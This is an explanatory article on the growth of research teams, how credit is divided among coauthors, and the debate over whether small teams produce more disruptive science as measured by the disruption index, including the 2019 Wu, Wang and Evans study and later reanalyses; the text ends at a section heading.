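# Team size, collaboration and individual credit in research

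## Why has research moved to teams, and why does that hide who did what?

Teams write most scientific papers today. In the 1950s mathematicians and social scientists usually published alone, but now the typical paper in nearly every field outside the humanities has two or more authors. Scholars who study science ask whether large and small teams produce different kinds of work, a question that became prominent in 2019 when *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, by Wu, Wang and Evans, reported a difference. They also ask how much of a joint result belongs to each contributor, which universities, funders and prize committees have to decide whenever they judge an individual's record. Both questions matter for AI alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend, because large company teams and small independent groups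 both work on it.

In this literature, *team size* means the number of authors listed on a paper. Nearly all the evidence uses this measure because authors are easy to count across millions of papers.

### How far teams have grown

The standard evidence is *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi, 2007), which counted authors on 19.9 million papers and inventors on 2.1 million US patents. In science and engineering, the mean number of authors per paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5 over 45 years. Teams wrote 17.5% of social science papers in 1955 and 51.5% in 2000. Even in mathematics, where laboratories and instruments hardly matter, the share written by teams rose from 19% to 57%. The humanities were the exception, with single authors still writing more than 90% of papers.

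The citation advantage of team-written papers has also grown. In science and engineering, a team-written paper received on average 1.7 times as many citations as a solo paper in 1955, and 2.1 times as many by 2000. In the 1950s the most heavily cited papers were more likely to come from solo authors, but by the end of the period a team-written science paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo one to reach 1,000 citations. A larger team has more people who may later cite their own paper, but when Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi removed self-citations, the advantage shrank by only 5 to 10%. Teamwork may not be the cause, however, because people chose whether to write together or alone, and promising or well-funded projects may attract more people.

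Later counts have found no field that escaped the trend. Thelwall and Maflahi (2022), in *Research coauthorship 1900–2020*, examined all 332 narrow fields in Scopus, a large database of journal articles, and found a rise in every one, with no sign of slowing. They used the geometric mean, which keeps a few enormous collaborations from dominating the average. (One of these, the ATLAS experiment in particle physics, had 2,862 members.)

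Computer science has also moved to larger teams. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) looked at arXiv, an online archive where researchers post papers, usually before formal publication. Computer science papers there had an average of 2.64 authors in 2010–2012 and 4.75 in 2023–2025. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth, 2025) found a similar rise in computer science journal articles, from 2.6 authors per paper in 2000 to 4.6 in 2024. At NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, the mean roughly tripled between 1987 and 2024, according to *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (Rangarajan and Krishnan, 2026).

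Company papers show some of the steepest growth in AI team size. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, collected about 127,000 AI papers from arXiv and used a language model to sort them by the authors' employers. Many papers gave too little information to classify, including 37% of those from 2025. For each year, the researchers checked 50 of the unclassified papers by hand and assigned the rest in the same proportions. The table gives mean authors per paper before and after that adjustment.

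| Authors' employers | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic only | 3.84 | 4.64 | 4.77 |
| Industry only | 4.63 | 8.04 | 7.73 |
| Both | 5.70 | 6.63 | 7.01 |
| Academic only, adjusted | 3.97 | 4.74 | 5.00 |
| Industry only, adjusted | 4.48 | 6.76 | 6.95 |
| Both, adjusted | 5.34 | 6.25 | 6.38 |

The 2024 mean of 8.04 authors per industry paper has a standard error of 0.78. For 1,902 papers, that implies a standard deviation of about 34 authors, compared with about 3 for academic papers. The spread could only be that wide if some papers had well over a hundred authors. Most industry teams were therefore probably much smaller than eight, and the mean grew partly because of a few giant projects.

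Larger teams also change what a publication list means. The average computer science author on arXiv appeared on 1.54 papers a year in the early period that Li and colleagues studied and on 2.36 in the late one, a rise of 53%. Suppose instead that each of a paper's *n* authors receives 1/*n* of it. Average output per author then equals average appearances divided by average team size:

output per author = appearances per author ÷ authors per paper

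The average author appeared on more papers a year, but team size grew faster, by 80%, so each author's equal share of the papers fell from 0.58 to 0.50 a year. The equal split is a bookkeeping convention and doesn't measure how much of the work each author did.

### Why teams grew

The most developed explanation is the *burden of knowledge*. *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (Jones, working paper 2005, journal article 2009) starts from the fact that people can inherit machines but not expertise. Every new researcher has to learn the field from the beginning, and each generation has more to learn. Researchers can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for original work, or learn a narrower area, which leaves them dependent on people who know the rest.

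Jones turned this into a model in which knowledge lies around a circle. A future inventor chooses how much of the circle to master, a breadth *b*, and needs an amount of education that rises with *b* × *D*, where *D* is the depth of knowledge at the time. Ideas arrive at random, and each requires some breadth *k*. The inventor can carry out an idea alone if *k* is no larger than *b*, and otherwise needs partners. As *D* grows, the same breadth takes more education. This does not automatically lead to teams, because invention may become more rewarding at the same time and people may be willing to get more education. But if *D* grows fast enough, inventors choose a smaller *b*, and a larger share of ideas needs a team.

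Jones illustrates this with the invention of the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed the theory with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn their design into a working chip. According to the account Jones quotes, Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did, and the project lagged until he took it on.

To test the model, Jones assembled inventors' patent histories and found the ages of 55,000 of the inventors. Each decade, age at first invention rose by 0.6 years, a measure of specialisation by 6%, and the number of inventors per US patent by 17%. Teams were also larger in fields where each patent drew on more earlier knowledge. These findings fit the argument, though other changes over the same decades could have produced the trends.

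*Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2013) uses the collapse of the Soviet Union to separate the effect of the burden of knowledge from other explanations for larger teams. Soviet mathematicians led the world in some branches of theoretical mathematics, such as partial differential equations, but their government kept them and much of their work isolated. After the collapse, mathematicians elsewhere suddenly had a lot of new work to learn in those branches and much less in others. The paper compares team sizes in the two groups of branches over the 20 years before and after 1990, leaving out papers with Soviet coauthors. Mean team size rose from 1.34 to 1.78 where Soviet work had been strong and from 1.26 to 1.55 where it had been weak. After controls, the extra growth in the Soviet-strong branches was about 8%.

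The details support the knowledge explanation. The gap began to widen only after 1990, and authors in the affected branches cited more Soviet work and became more specialised. The pattern also appeared in Japanese journals, although few Soviet mathematicians moved to Japan. Cheaper email or air travel would have affected all branches alike. But team size also rose by 23% in the branches with little Soviet work, so the shock accounts for only part of the growth. Agrawal and colleagues do not rule out other causes.

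Costly equipment is one reason research has moved to teams. Particle accelerators are too expensive for each group of physicists to build its own, so they have to share. But equipment cannot explain the whole shift, because Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi found team size growing nearly as fast in mathematics, economics and sociology, where costly equipment is less important. Cheaper travel and communication would fit a rise in every field at once, but their effect is hard to isolate because they affected every field, which leaves none for comparison.

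Author lists may also have grown faster than the groups doing the work, because authorship norms have loosened. Laboratory heads may now list as coauthors people they would once have thanked in the acknowledgements. Researchers under pressure to publish may also spread their risk over many joint projects. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that honorary authorship, which means naming people who contributed little or nothing, explains part of the growth. Their evidence is that output per author, with each paper split equally among its authors, fell by about 10% between 2000 and 2020 across the 23 fields they studied, even though better tools should have made collaboration easier.

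This is weak evidence for honorary authorship. Coordinating a large team takes time, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, and an average can also stay low because the people in it change. Li and colleagues found this in computer science between 2021 and 2025. Authors who published in both years raised their equal-split output by 41%, but the overall average hardly changed because many newcomers joined, each producing about a third as much as a continuing author.

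### Contribution, counterfactual contribution and credit

Three terms make it easier to say what belongs to whom. A person's *contribution* is what they did for a piece of research, such as proposing the idea, building the apparatus or analysing the data. Their *counterfactual contribution* is how much worse or later the result would have been without them. *Credit* is the recognition they receive, which may match neither.

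Counterfactual contribution depends on who else was available. Faggin's was large because hardly anyone could have replaced him. A technician who spends a year on careful measurements has done a lot of work, but if a dozen colleagues could have made them, the result might have been much the same without that technician. Credit can follow a different rule. In Jones's model, the person with the idea takes all the income, even when the idea is useless without partners, because possible partners compete to join and will help for nothing.

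Credit can't be divided by measuring each person's counterfactual contribution, because these contributions can sum to more than the whole result. Suppose that A alone would produce a result worth 4, and B alone a result worth 2, while together they produce one worth 12. Without A, only B's 2 would remain, so A's counterfactual contribution is 12 − 2 = 10. Without B, A's 4 would remain, so B's is 12 − 4 = 8. The two contributions sum to 18, but the result is worth only 12.

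The excess comes from the gain that A and B make by working together. Separately they would produce 6 in total, and the other 6 exists only because of the partnership. Removing either person destroys that joint gain, so adding the two losses counts it twice. (When two people have the same skills the sum can fall short of the whole, since each could cover for the other.)

Dividing the 12 therefore requires a further rule. Equal shares give 6 each. Shares in proportion to solo output give A 8 and B 4. If each person keeps the value of their solo output and they split the joint gain equally, A gets 7 and B gets 5. People can argue for any of these on grounds of fairness or incentives, but the production figures give no reason to choose one over another. In real research, even the solo outputs of 4 and 2 would be unknown, because A and B would have done the project only once, together.

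The burden of knowledge makes it even harder to tell who did what. Specialists collaborate because none of them can finish the work alone, and the less each could do alone, the more of the result exists only because they worked together.

### What an author count leaves out

The author list is not even a reliable record of who was on the team. Thelwall and Maflahi point out that authorship criteria vary. Some groups list only major contributors as authors and thank everyone else in the acknowledgements, and some helpers receive no formal recognition. A laboratory head may be listed as last author for managing the laboratory, without having done anything specific for the study, and a few authors may have taken no part. The number of authors is therefore higher than the team size for some papers and lower for others, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

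Authorship conventions differ even within AI. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 computer vision paper with 100 authors that summarised the results of research competitions, whose organisers typically name every member of the participating teams as a coauthor. A 77-author paper from the same year, on tests for language-generating systems in many languages, needed many people to collect data and build software. Both count as very large teams in the statistics, although competition teams work separately and contributors to a software project may need to work closely together.

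## What did the 2019 study of small and large teams find?

In February 2019, Wu and colleagues reported in *Nature* that smaller teams tended to disrupt science and technology with new ideas, while larger teams tended to develop existing ones. They compared more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi had already shown that teams collect more citations than solo authors, but citation counts don't show whether a paper opened a new line of research or completed an old one. Wu and colleagues tried to measure that difference, and their result depends on how they measured disruption.

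### How the disruption index works

The measure, now usually called the *disruption index* (DI), comes from *A Dynamic Network Measure of Technological Change* (Funk and Owen-Smith, 2017). Funk and Owen-Smith designed it for patents, which must cite the earlier inventions they build on. Later inventors should cite an invention without its predecessors if it breaks with them, and together with its predecessors if it improves on them.

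The same reasoning works for papers. To score a paper, a researcher takes the works in its reference list and sorts later papers into three groups:

- *N_F* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references.
- *N_B* is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- *N_R* is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself.

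DI = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

Suppose 60 later papers cite the paper but not its references, 20 cite both, and 120 cite only the references. Then DI = (60 − 20) / (60 + 20 + 120) = 40/200 = 0.2. This is the average score if each later paper in those three groups counts as +1, −1 and 0, respectively. The index is +1 when every later paper cites the paper but not its references, and −1 when every later paper cites both.

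The third group pulls the score towards zero but can't change its sign. If the references in the example were so famous that 1,120 later papers cited only them, the DI would drop from 0.2 to 0.03. *N_R* tends to be very large in practice, and according to *A proposal to improve the calculation of the disruption index* (2024), this pushes most papers' scores close to zero.

The patents Funk and Owen-Smith studied include clear cases at both ends of the index. A Columbia University patent on inserting foreign genes into cells had a score of 0.95 by 2010. Of the nearly 340 later patents that cited it, only one also cited its predecessors. A Monsanto patent on a soybean variety that tolerates the company's weedkiller scored −0.85, because all 150 patents that cited it also cited earlier technology it built on. Funk and Owen-Smith stress that the index measures the direction of an invention's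 effect, not its size, so a work with ten citations can score as high as one with ten thousand.

Wu and colleagues were the first to apply the index to scientific papers on a large scale. An earlier version of the study, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017), illustrates the index with two famous physics papers that received similar numbers of citations. One, by Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld, introduced self-organised criticality, a theory of how some systems drift by themselves into a state where a small disturbance can set off a large one. Most papers that cite it don't cite its references. The other, by Davis and colleagues, reported using sodium atoms to make a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that physicists had long predicted. Papers that cite it almost always cite the work it built on as well.

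### How disruption changed with team size

According to *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, from the University of Chicago, where Evans worked, the data covered 44 million articles from the Web of Science database, 5 million US patents and 16 million software projects from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Software projects do not have reference lists, so Wu and colleagues counted one project as citing another when a core member of the first copied code from the second while working on the first. Core members were those who made more edits than the project's average contributor.

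The study had much less data on patents and software than on papers, and less than the total of 65 million suggests. In the 2017 version, the patent network contained about 1.3 million patents, all from 2002 or later. The software network contained only 26,900 projects, fewer than one in 500 of those collected, and 69% of them had the maximum score of 1.

Because so many papers have a DI near zero, Wu and colleagues ranked works by their DI and reported percentiles. They found that as teams grew from one member to 50, disruption fell by 70 percentile points for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software.

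The raw scores changed far less. In a sample of 88,863 researchers with Google Scholar profiles, Wu and colleagues estimated that each additional author lowered a paper's DI by 0.00027, on a scale from −1 to +1. At that rate, 49 extra authors would lower it by about 0.013. Such a small change can still move a paper a long way in the ranking because many papers score close to zero. The percentiles therefore show that the ordering by team size is consistent, but they are a poor measure of how differently later researchers treated the papers.

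Solo authors and teams of five were equally likely to produce a paper in the top 5% for citations, but solo authors were 72% more likely to produce one in the top 5% for disruption. Teams of ten were 50% more likely to write a highly cited paper, but they rarely wrote one of the most disruptive. The gap in disruption between small and large teams was widest among highly cited papers, so large numbers of little-cited solo papers can't explain it.

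The pattern held in every decade and in about 90% of the disciplines. The consistent exceptions were fields such as engineering and computing, where researchers publish mainly at conferences. The Web of Science data covered only journals, so the study shows little about computer science, including most AI research.

The result was less stable for patents. Both applicants and patent examiners add citations to US patents, but Wu and colleagues used only the applicants' because examiners cite competing inventions, which the new invention may not have built on. This choice is sensible, but the direction of the finding depends on it. When they repeated the analysis for 2009 with the examiners' citations, disruption rose with team size. Funk and Owen-Smith had also found a very weak positive correlation, of 0.02, between the number of inventors and disruption in 2.9 million patents.

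The basic decline is easy to reproduce for papers. *SciSciNet*, an open collection of data for research on science, shows it across 48.6 million publications. Researchers have since disputed what the decline means. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) reports the opposite pattern under a different measure, while *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025) defends the original finding.

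### Comparing people with themselves

Small teams might score higher because different kinds of people work in them. A theorist who writes alone and a physicist at a particle accelerator differ in much more than their number of coauthors. Wu and colleagues controlled for this with *author fixed effects*, which compare each paper with the average for the same author. If the difference came entirely from the kinds of people who join small teams, it should vanish in this comparison.

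When Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same person, the fall in DI per additional author shrank from 0.00027 to 0.00018, about two-thirds of the original figure. They then also controlled for topic. They trained a neural network on titles and abstracts to place each paper in a 100-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and included all 100 coordinates in the model. This reduced the fall only slightly, to 0.00017, which is more than 60% of the original.

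This is the study's best evidence that team size itself matters, because it rules out stable differences between people in talent, taste or training. It doesn't rule out differences between one person's projects. A researcher may pursue a speculative idea alone and bring in ten colleagues for an experiment that everyone agrees is worth doing. Both papers would have the same author and could have similar abstracts, but the project would have determined the team size. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their topic control may miss such detailed differences. The remaining two-thirds therefore combines any effect of team size with the effect of which projects people choose to share.

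Mirta Galesic, who studies human social dynamics at the Santa Fe Institute, suggested another explanation to The Conversation. An unconventional idea may start with a few people and attract money and colleagues only after it survives early tests. Small teams would then work on the idea early and large teams later, and adding people would not have made the work less disruptive.

### Nobel Prize papers and reviews

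Wu and colleagues also checked whether the index agreed with other judgements of which papers are groundbreaking. They compared 877 Nobel Prize-winning papers with a control group, and review articles, which summarise existing research, with the papers they reviewed. The Scientist reported that the Nobel papers tended to fall within the top 2% for disruption and the reviews within the bottom 46%. The Nobel result is striking, but the review result is weaker than it sounds because the bottom 46% includes nearly half of all papers. Academics also named papers they considered disruptive or developmental, and Physics World's *Avoid large groups to be a disruptive scientist* (2019) reports that their choices matched the index.

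Among Nobel papers, those by smaller teams were more disruptive, according to the University of Chicago. Reviews with several authors were considerably less disruptive than those with few. The decline with team size remained when Wu and colleagues removed reviews from the data. Solo authors and small teams write most reviews, so including them might have been expected to lower the average for small teams and hide part of the difference.

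### Why small teams might be more disruptive

Wu and colleagues looked for an explanation in each paper's references, measuring how old they were and how often they had been cited. Solo authors and small teams cited older and less popular work, and reliance on recent successes grew steadily with each additional team member. Ignorance of obscure papers is probably not the reason, since a large team has more people who might remember them. Evans told The Conversation that a big group has to find common ground, which is usually "yesterday's hits".

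The choice of references also affects the index directly. In the earlier example, 80 later papers cite the paper. If its references are so obscure that only 30 later papers cite any of them, at most 30 can cite both the paper and any of its references. At least 50 must then cite the paper alone, so its DI can't fall below (50 − 30)/80 = 0.25, however much it builds on earlier work. Wu seems to have noticed this connection early. In *Small Teams Think Deep*, his account of the project, he describes disruption as an eclipse, in which a new paper blocks the view of the older ones behind it, and recalls that this image led to the prediction that small teams would cite less visible work. The finding about references therefore partly reflects the same citation pattern and isn't fully independent support.

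Small teams also waited longer for recognition. Wu and colleagues measured this with the *sleeping beauty index*, which is high when a paper goes almost unnoticed for years and then receives a burst of citations. It is zero when citations grow steadily and negative when they peak early. Teams of one or two averaged four times the index of teams of ten. Large teams build on popular recent work, and the many researchers already working on the same problems can use their results at once. A small team that revives a forgotten idea may have to wait for other researchers to become interested in it.

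The delay makes disruptive work risky for the people who attempt it. Disruptive papers were more likely than developmental ones to be among the least cited from the start, and this disadvantage took about 40 years to disappear. They also became more likely to be among the most cited 1%, but only after 20 years or more. A hiring committee or funder that looks at the last five years of citations would therefore see most of the early disadvantage but miss most of the later advantage.

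Wu and colleagues also argue that large teams eventually take up what small teams start. They traced citations to 2,640 papers by at most three authors that drew few citations for a long time and then became very influential, and found that the share of citations coming from larger teams rose over time. This is poor evidence for a special relationship between small and large teams, because citations to almost any old paper would have come increasingly from larger teams. In the same data, the share of papers with three or fewer authors fell from 91% in 1954 to 37% in 2014.

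Incentives may explain why small teams choose riskier work. A large team needs a steady supply of grants to pay its members, and a public failure can damage many reputations at once. Evans told Physics World that small teams have more to gain and less to lose from disruption, since they can't compete with large teams at extending established work. John Walsh, who studies innovation, similarly told The Conversation that a small team can take a chance because it has less money and fewer careers at stake. These arguments are plausible, but Wu and colleagues had no data on what teams expected to gain or feared to lose.

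Wu and colleagues' findings suggest that a team's source of funding may matter as well as its size. They examined about 4.9 million papers from 2008 to 2012, of which 2.7 million acknowledged support from major government funders. Small teams with this support were no more disruptive than large ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that reviewers may prefer safe proposals, that applicants may write safe proposals because they expect this, or that a team may feel bound to the plan it proposed. But the citation data ended in 2014, only two to six years after these papers appeared. Given the delayed recognition described in the study, that may have been too soon to see what the small teams had achieved.

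### What the authors recommended

Wu and colleagues described both small and large teams as essential and recommended policies that support a diversity of team sizes. Some experiments, such as those at the Large Hadron Collider, are impossible without a huge collaboration. But Wu and colleagues were concerned that funders were putting more and more money into large teams while small ones became rarer.

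The advice to funders became more cautious between the two versions. In 2017 Wu and colleagues recommended that funders "support the critical role small teams play" in expanding knowledge. In the published text, they instead asked funders to "investigate the critical role that small teams appear to have" (quoted in Leibel and Bornmann, 2025, *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*). Evans went further in the University of Chicago's announcement, urging funders to behave like venture capitalists and back many small, largely disconnected projects, accepting that most would fail.

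The study can't show that moving money from large teams to small ones would work, because it describes papers that teams chose to write under the funding rules of their time and didn't test such a change. The result on government grants is a reason for doubt, and Wu and colleagues warned that sponsoring small teams directly might not preserve what makes them different.

### Disruption, originality and importance

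The DI records which works later authors cite together. Treating it as a measure of originality assumes that citations show where ideas came from. Leibel and Bornmann point out that authors also cite papers to persuade readers, to criticise or out of habit. An original paper can score low because later authors keep citing the classics alongside it, and a less original one can score high if later authors find it convenient to cite instead of the older literature.

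Many readers nevertheless took the study to be about originality. Scientific American's *If You Want Creative Solutions, Keep Your Team Small* concluded that large teams solve problems while small ones "generate new problems to solve", and that size itself explained the difference. According to *Revolutionary discoveries and the disruption index*, others connected the index with the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's theory of scientific revolutions, in which a field occasionally overturns its basic assumptions. But most scores are close to zero, so a paper can rank in the top few per cent without overturning a field's assumptions.

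Important papers are not always disruptive. The sodium experiment by Davis and colleagues earned a share of the 2001 Nobel Prize in Physics, yet *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026) reports its DI as −0.55. The same study found negative scores for 107 of 511 Nobel-winning papers, or 21%. Nobel papers were more than ten times as likely as ordinary papers to be highly disruptive, and three to six times as likely to be strongly developmental. The first detection of gravitational waves, reported in a paper with more than 1,000 authors, also led to a Nobel Prize. Evans told The Conversation that it was possibly "the most conservative experiment in history", because it tested a prediction that Einstein had made alone a century earlier.

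## Does the small-team advantage survive reanalysis?

Researchers who have reanalysed the 2019 finding disagree about whether disruption falls or rises with team size. With the original disruption index and no further adjustment, scores fall as teams grow. When researchers adjust for the length of reference lists, for citations or for who the authors are, some still find a small fall and others a small rise. Most of the dispute is about which adjustments are right.

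### How a longer reference list lowers the score

A paper's DI depends partly on how many works it cites and how popular they are. The example paper in the last section had *N_F* = 60, *N_B* = 20 and *N_R* = 120, which gave it a DI of 0.2. Suppose its authors had cited one more work, a famous one. Ten of the 60 papers in *N_F* also cite the famous work, so they move to *N_B*. Another 200 papers cite the famous work but not the paper, so they join *N_R*. The new score is

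DI = (50 − 30) / (50 + 30 + 320) = 20/400 = 0.05

The research is the same, but the score has dropped by three-quarters. Moving ten papers halved the numerator and adding 200 new ones doubled the denominator, so either change alone would have halved the score.

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) argue in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* that growth in the number of papers and in the length of their reference lists, which they call *citation inflation*, distorts comparisons of disruption scores over time. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020, and the total number of citations made each year doubles about every 14 years. Teams grew over the same decades, so a study that pools old and new papers could find lower disruption scores for large teams simply because more of their papers are recent.

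Petersen and colleagues tested the argument in two ways. First, they simulated citation networks in which originality played no part. The average DI fell as reference lists grew and began to rise when the lists stopped growing. Second, they used a change at the journal *PNAS*, which in 2011 began publishing some long articles online only, as *PNAS Plus*. These articles resembled the journal's others in citations and team size but averaged 57 references instead of 41. Their scores were slightly closer to zero, and the longer lists accounted for the whole difference. Because this test ignored whether scores were positive or negative, it shows that long lists pull scores toward zero, but not that they make disruptive papers look developmental.

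Huang and Xie found more direct evidence of a mechanical effect. Across about 47 million papers, the mean DI fell steeply as reference lists lengthened, reached its lowest point at around 30 references and then stayed near zero. When they shuffled the citations at random, which removed any real information about disruption, about 85% of the fall remained.

Citation inflation can't fully explain the 2019 result, because Wu and colleagues found the decline within every decade. Reference lists could explain the decline within a decade only if large teams cited more works than small teams. Huang and Xie's figures partly support this. In the 2010s, solo papers averaged 35.8 references, four-author papers 34.7 and papers with ten or more authors 43.1. In the 1980s, solo papers had the longest lists, averaging 24.7 references against 22.3 for the largest teams. But averages don't capture the full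 effect of list length, because the DI is most sensitive to it when lists are very short, and an unusually large share of solo papers have very short lists.

*The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025) defends the index, arguing that it mainly measures whether a paper displaces its most-cited reference, as light bulbs displaced candles. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) expresses the same idea as a ratio between citations to that reference and citations to the paper itself. On this view, the lower score in the example is correct because the paper built on a famous work and did not replace it. But if the paper had not cited the famous work, it would have scored 0.2 instead of 0.05 with the same content and later influence, so the index measures citing habits as well as displacement.

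### Records with missing references

The index fails completely when a database lists no references for a paper. No later paper can then count towards *N_B* or *N_R*, so a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) reports that 8.9 million of the 39.9 million papers taken from SciSciNet had this score. The database listed no references for 97% of those 8.9 million. When the researchers checked a random sample of papers with no listed references, 93% did have references in the original document.

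Holst and colleagues were challenging a related claim, reported by Park, Leahey and Funk in *Nature* in 2023, that papers and patents were becoming less disruptive over time. Older records have more gaps, so average disruption scores would fall as record-keeping improved, even if science stayed the same. The false maximum scores went unnoticed partly because a bug in the plotting software dropped them from the histograms.

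*Nature* published a version of the critique in August 2026, under the milder title *Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption*. According to VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, almost the entire decline disappears after correction. Park, Leahey and Funk replied that the decline remains large even under their critics' model. According to INSEAD, Park's business school, they also said that a fifth of the works in the critics' sample were not research. Non-research works such as editorials, obituaries and children's books often have no references to record.

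Missing references could also inflate the scores of small teams, because older papers have more gaps in their records and fewer authors. But they can't explain the whole difference between small and large teams. Huang and Xie left out papers with fewer than five recorded references and still found that the unadjusted DI fell with team size. Leibel and Bornmann were stricter, using only papers with at least ten references, all of them indexed in the database. In their version of Wu and colleagues' model, DI still fell as team size increased.

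### A positive slope after five years

Petersen and colleagues also objected to the 2019 study's use of percentiles, which make small differences in score look large. Their own figures imply that the scores' standard deviation, a measure of their typical spread, is only about 0.0075. Dividing a difference by the standard deviation shows how large it is compared with the ordinary variation between papers.

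They then estimated the relationship between team size and disruption in 7.8 million journal articles from 1995 to 2015. They compared each article with others from the same journal and year, and controlled for its numbers of references and citations. They counted only citations from the first five years after publication (a five-year *citation window*). Disruption now rose slightly with team size. The difference between teams of 2 and teams of 25 was 0.09 standard deviations, which Petersen and colleagues describe as "at the level of noise" and too small to guide policy. Their analysis is therefore better evidence that team size hardly affects disruption than that large teams are more disruptive.

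In 2025 Lin and colleagues replied that the short window had produced the positive slope. Small teams often wait longer for recognition, as the 2019 study had found, so five years may be too soon to judge them. Lin and colleagues applied one of Petersen's models to 1.9 million papers from six publication years between 1995 and 2019, counting citations up to 2020. They reproduced the positive slope for the 2015 papers, which had a five-year window. For papers with at least ten years of citations, the slope was negative, even with controls for references and citations.

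The papers with longer windows were also older, so something else about earlier decades could have caused the difference. Lin and colleagues therefore compared two windows for the same 676,831 papers from 2005 and found the same reversal. They describe the longer window as 20 years, although data ending in 2020 would allow only 15. The reversal is still good evidence that the window matters in this model.

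Other evidence makes the window look less important. Huang and Xie examined papers from before 1990, and the unadjusted DI fell with team size in every window they tested, from 2 to 30 years. So a short window doesn't produce a positive slope without the controls. Leibel and Bornmann tested four windows in many models, and on average longer windows moved the estimate very slightly in favour of large teams, the opposite of what Lin and colleagues' explanation predicts. This average over many models doesn't refute the result for Petersen's model, but the explanation may not apply much beyond that model.

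### Trying every reasonable model

The two sides had used different databases, windows and controls, so it was hard to tell which choice had caused their disagreement. Leibel and Bornmann addressed this with a *multiverse analysis*, in which researchers run every combination of the defensible choices on the same data. They used 108,322 papers from 2000 to 2005 and made six choices:

- how many of a paper's references a later paper must cite before it counts towards *N_B* (from one to five)
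- how long to count citations (5, 10 or 15 years, or up to 2023)
- whether to control for the number of citations
- whether to control for the number of references
- whether to leave out papers with extreme numbers of citations or references
- whether to include author fixed effects, which compare papers by the same person

The combinations give 5 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 320 models. The first choice is included because citing a single shared reference may mean little. *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* (2023) explains that later papers are likely to cite a very famous reference even when the paper under study was disruptive. Requiring five shared references filters out many of these weak links.

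Leibel and Bornmann reproduced both earlier results using the same set of papers. In Wu and colleagues' model, each additional author lowered the predicted disruption score by 0.024 standard deviations, while in Petersen and colleagues' model, each one raised it by 0.006. Of the 320 models, 222 (69%) gave a statistically significant negative slope, 38 a significant positive one, and 60 no significant slope.

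Three choices changed the slope most. Adding author fixed effects lowered it by 0.0075 on average. Controlling for citations raised it by 0.0049, and requiring five shared references instead of one raised it by 0.0077. Each shift is large compared with the slopes themselves, which explains how two competent teams could reach opposite conclusions.

In the 2019 study, comparing papers by the same person made the decline smaller, as it should if people who write disruptive papers tend to prefer small teams. In Leibel and Bornmann's data, the same kind of comparison made the decline larger, which is puzzling. One possible reason is that this comparison includes a paper once for every author who qualifies for the sample. A seven-author paper can count seven times and a solo paper only once, so the comparison also changes how much weight large teams receive.

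Leibel and Bornmann next removed the models they found hard to defend. They kept only models with author fixed effects and a control for citations, and dropped the five-year window. The slope was negative and statistically significant in 58 of the remaining 60 models, and significantly positive in none. The average slope was −0.0091 standard deviations per additional author.

This near-unanimity depends on which models they removed, and some of those decisions are open to argument. They controlled for citations because a highly cited paper need not be disruptive. But if larger teams receive more citations because they are larger, this control removes part of the effect the model is meant to measure. It probably matters little for the direction of the result, since leaving it out would tend to make the slope more negative. They could not decide whether to control for references, so they kept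 models with and without that control. A long reference list may distort the score, but a short one may be a real sign that a paper has few predecessors.

The effect of team size is small. Going from two authors to seven, a range that covers more than three-quarters of the papers, lowers the score by 5 × 0.0091, or about 5% of a standard deviation. In the most negative of the 60 models, the drop is 8%. By comparison, the gap between the median author and one at the 90th percentile for disruption is 30% of a standard deviation. That figure probably exaggerates the lasting differences between people, because the average author had only about three papers in the sample and a single unusual paper could change their score a lot.

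The sample is also narrow. Only about 2% of the database's papers from those years had all their references indexed, and 95% of those analysed came from the natural sciences and medicine. Even so, Leibel and Bornmann (*Quantitative Science Studies*, June 2026) make a good case that the effect is too small to support far-reaching recommendations on research policy.

### Removing references to make teams comparable

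In October 2026, Huang and Xie argued that the small-team advantage reverses once the problem with reference lists is solved. They first tried to solve it within the original index by randomly deleting references from papers with two or more authors until each team size had the same distribution of reference counts as solo papers. When they recalculated the DI, scores that had fallen with team size now rose with it, whatever the citation window.

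This procedure treats the two groups differently. Suppose a team's paper has 30 references, and a later paper cites it together with one of them. If Huang and Xie delete 20 references at random, the shared reference has a one-in-three chance of remaining. If it is deleted, the later paper moves from *N_B* to *N_F* and the team's paper looks more disruptive. A solo paper with ten references keeps them all, including the works it relied on most.

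Deleting the team's extra references corrects a bias if they are mostly padding, but creates a bias in favour of large teams if they cite work the team actually drew on. Huang and Xie describe the exercise as a diagnostic test and don't claim that it isolates the effect of reference counts. The test shows that the DI is sensitive to reference lists, but it is weak evidence that large teams are more disruptive.

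### Scoring a paper against one reference at a time

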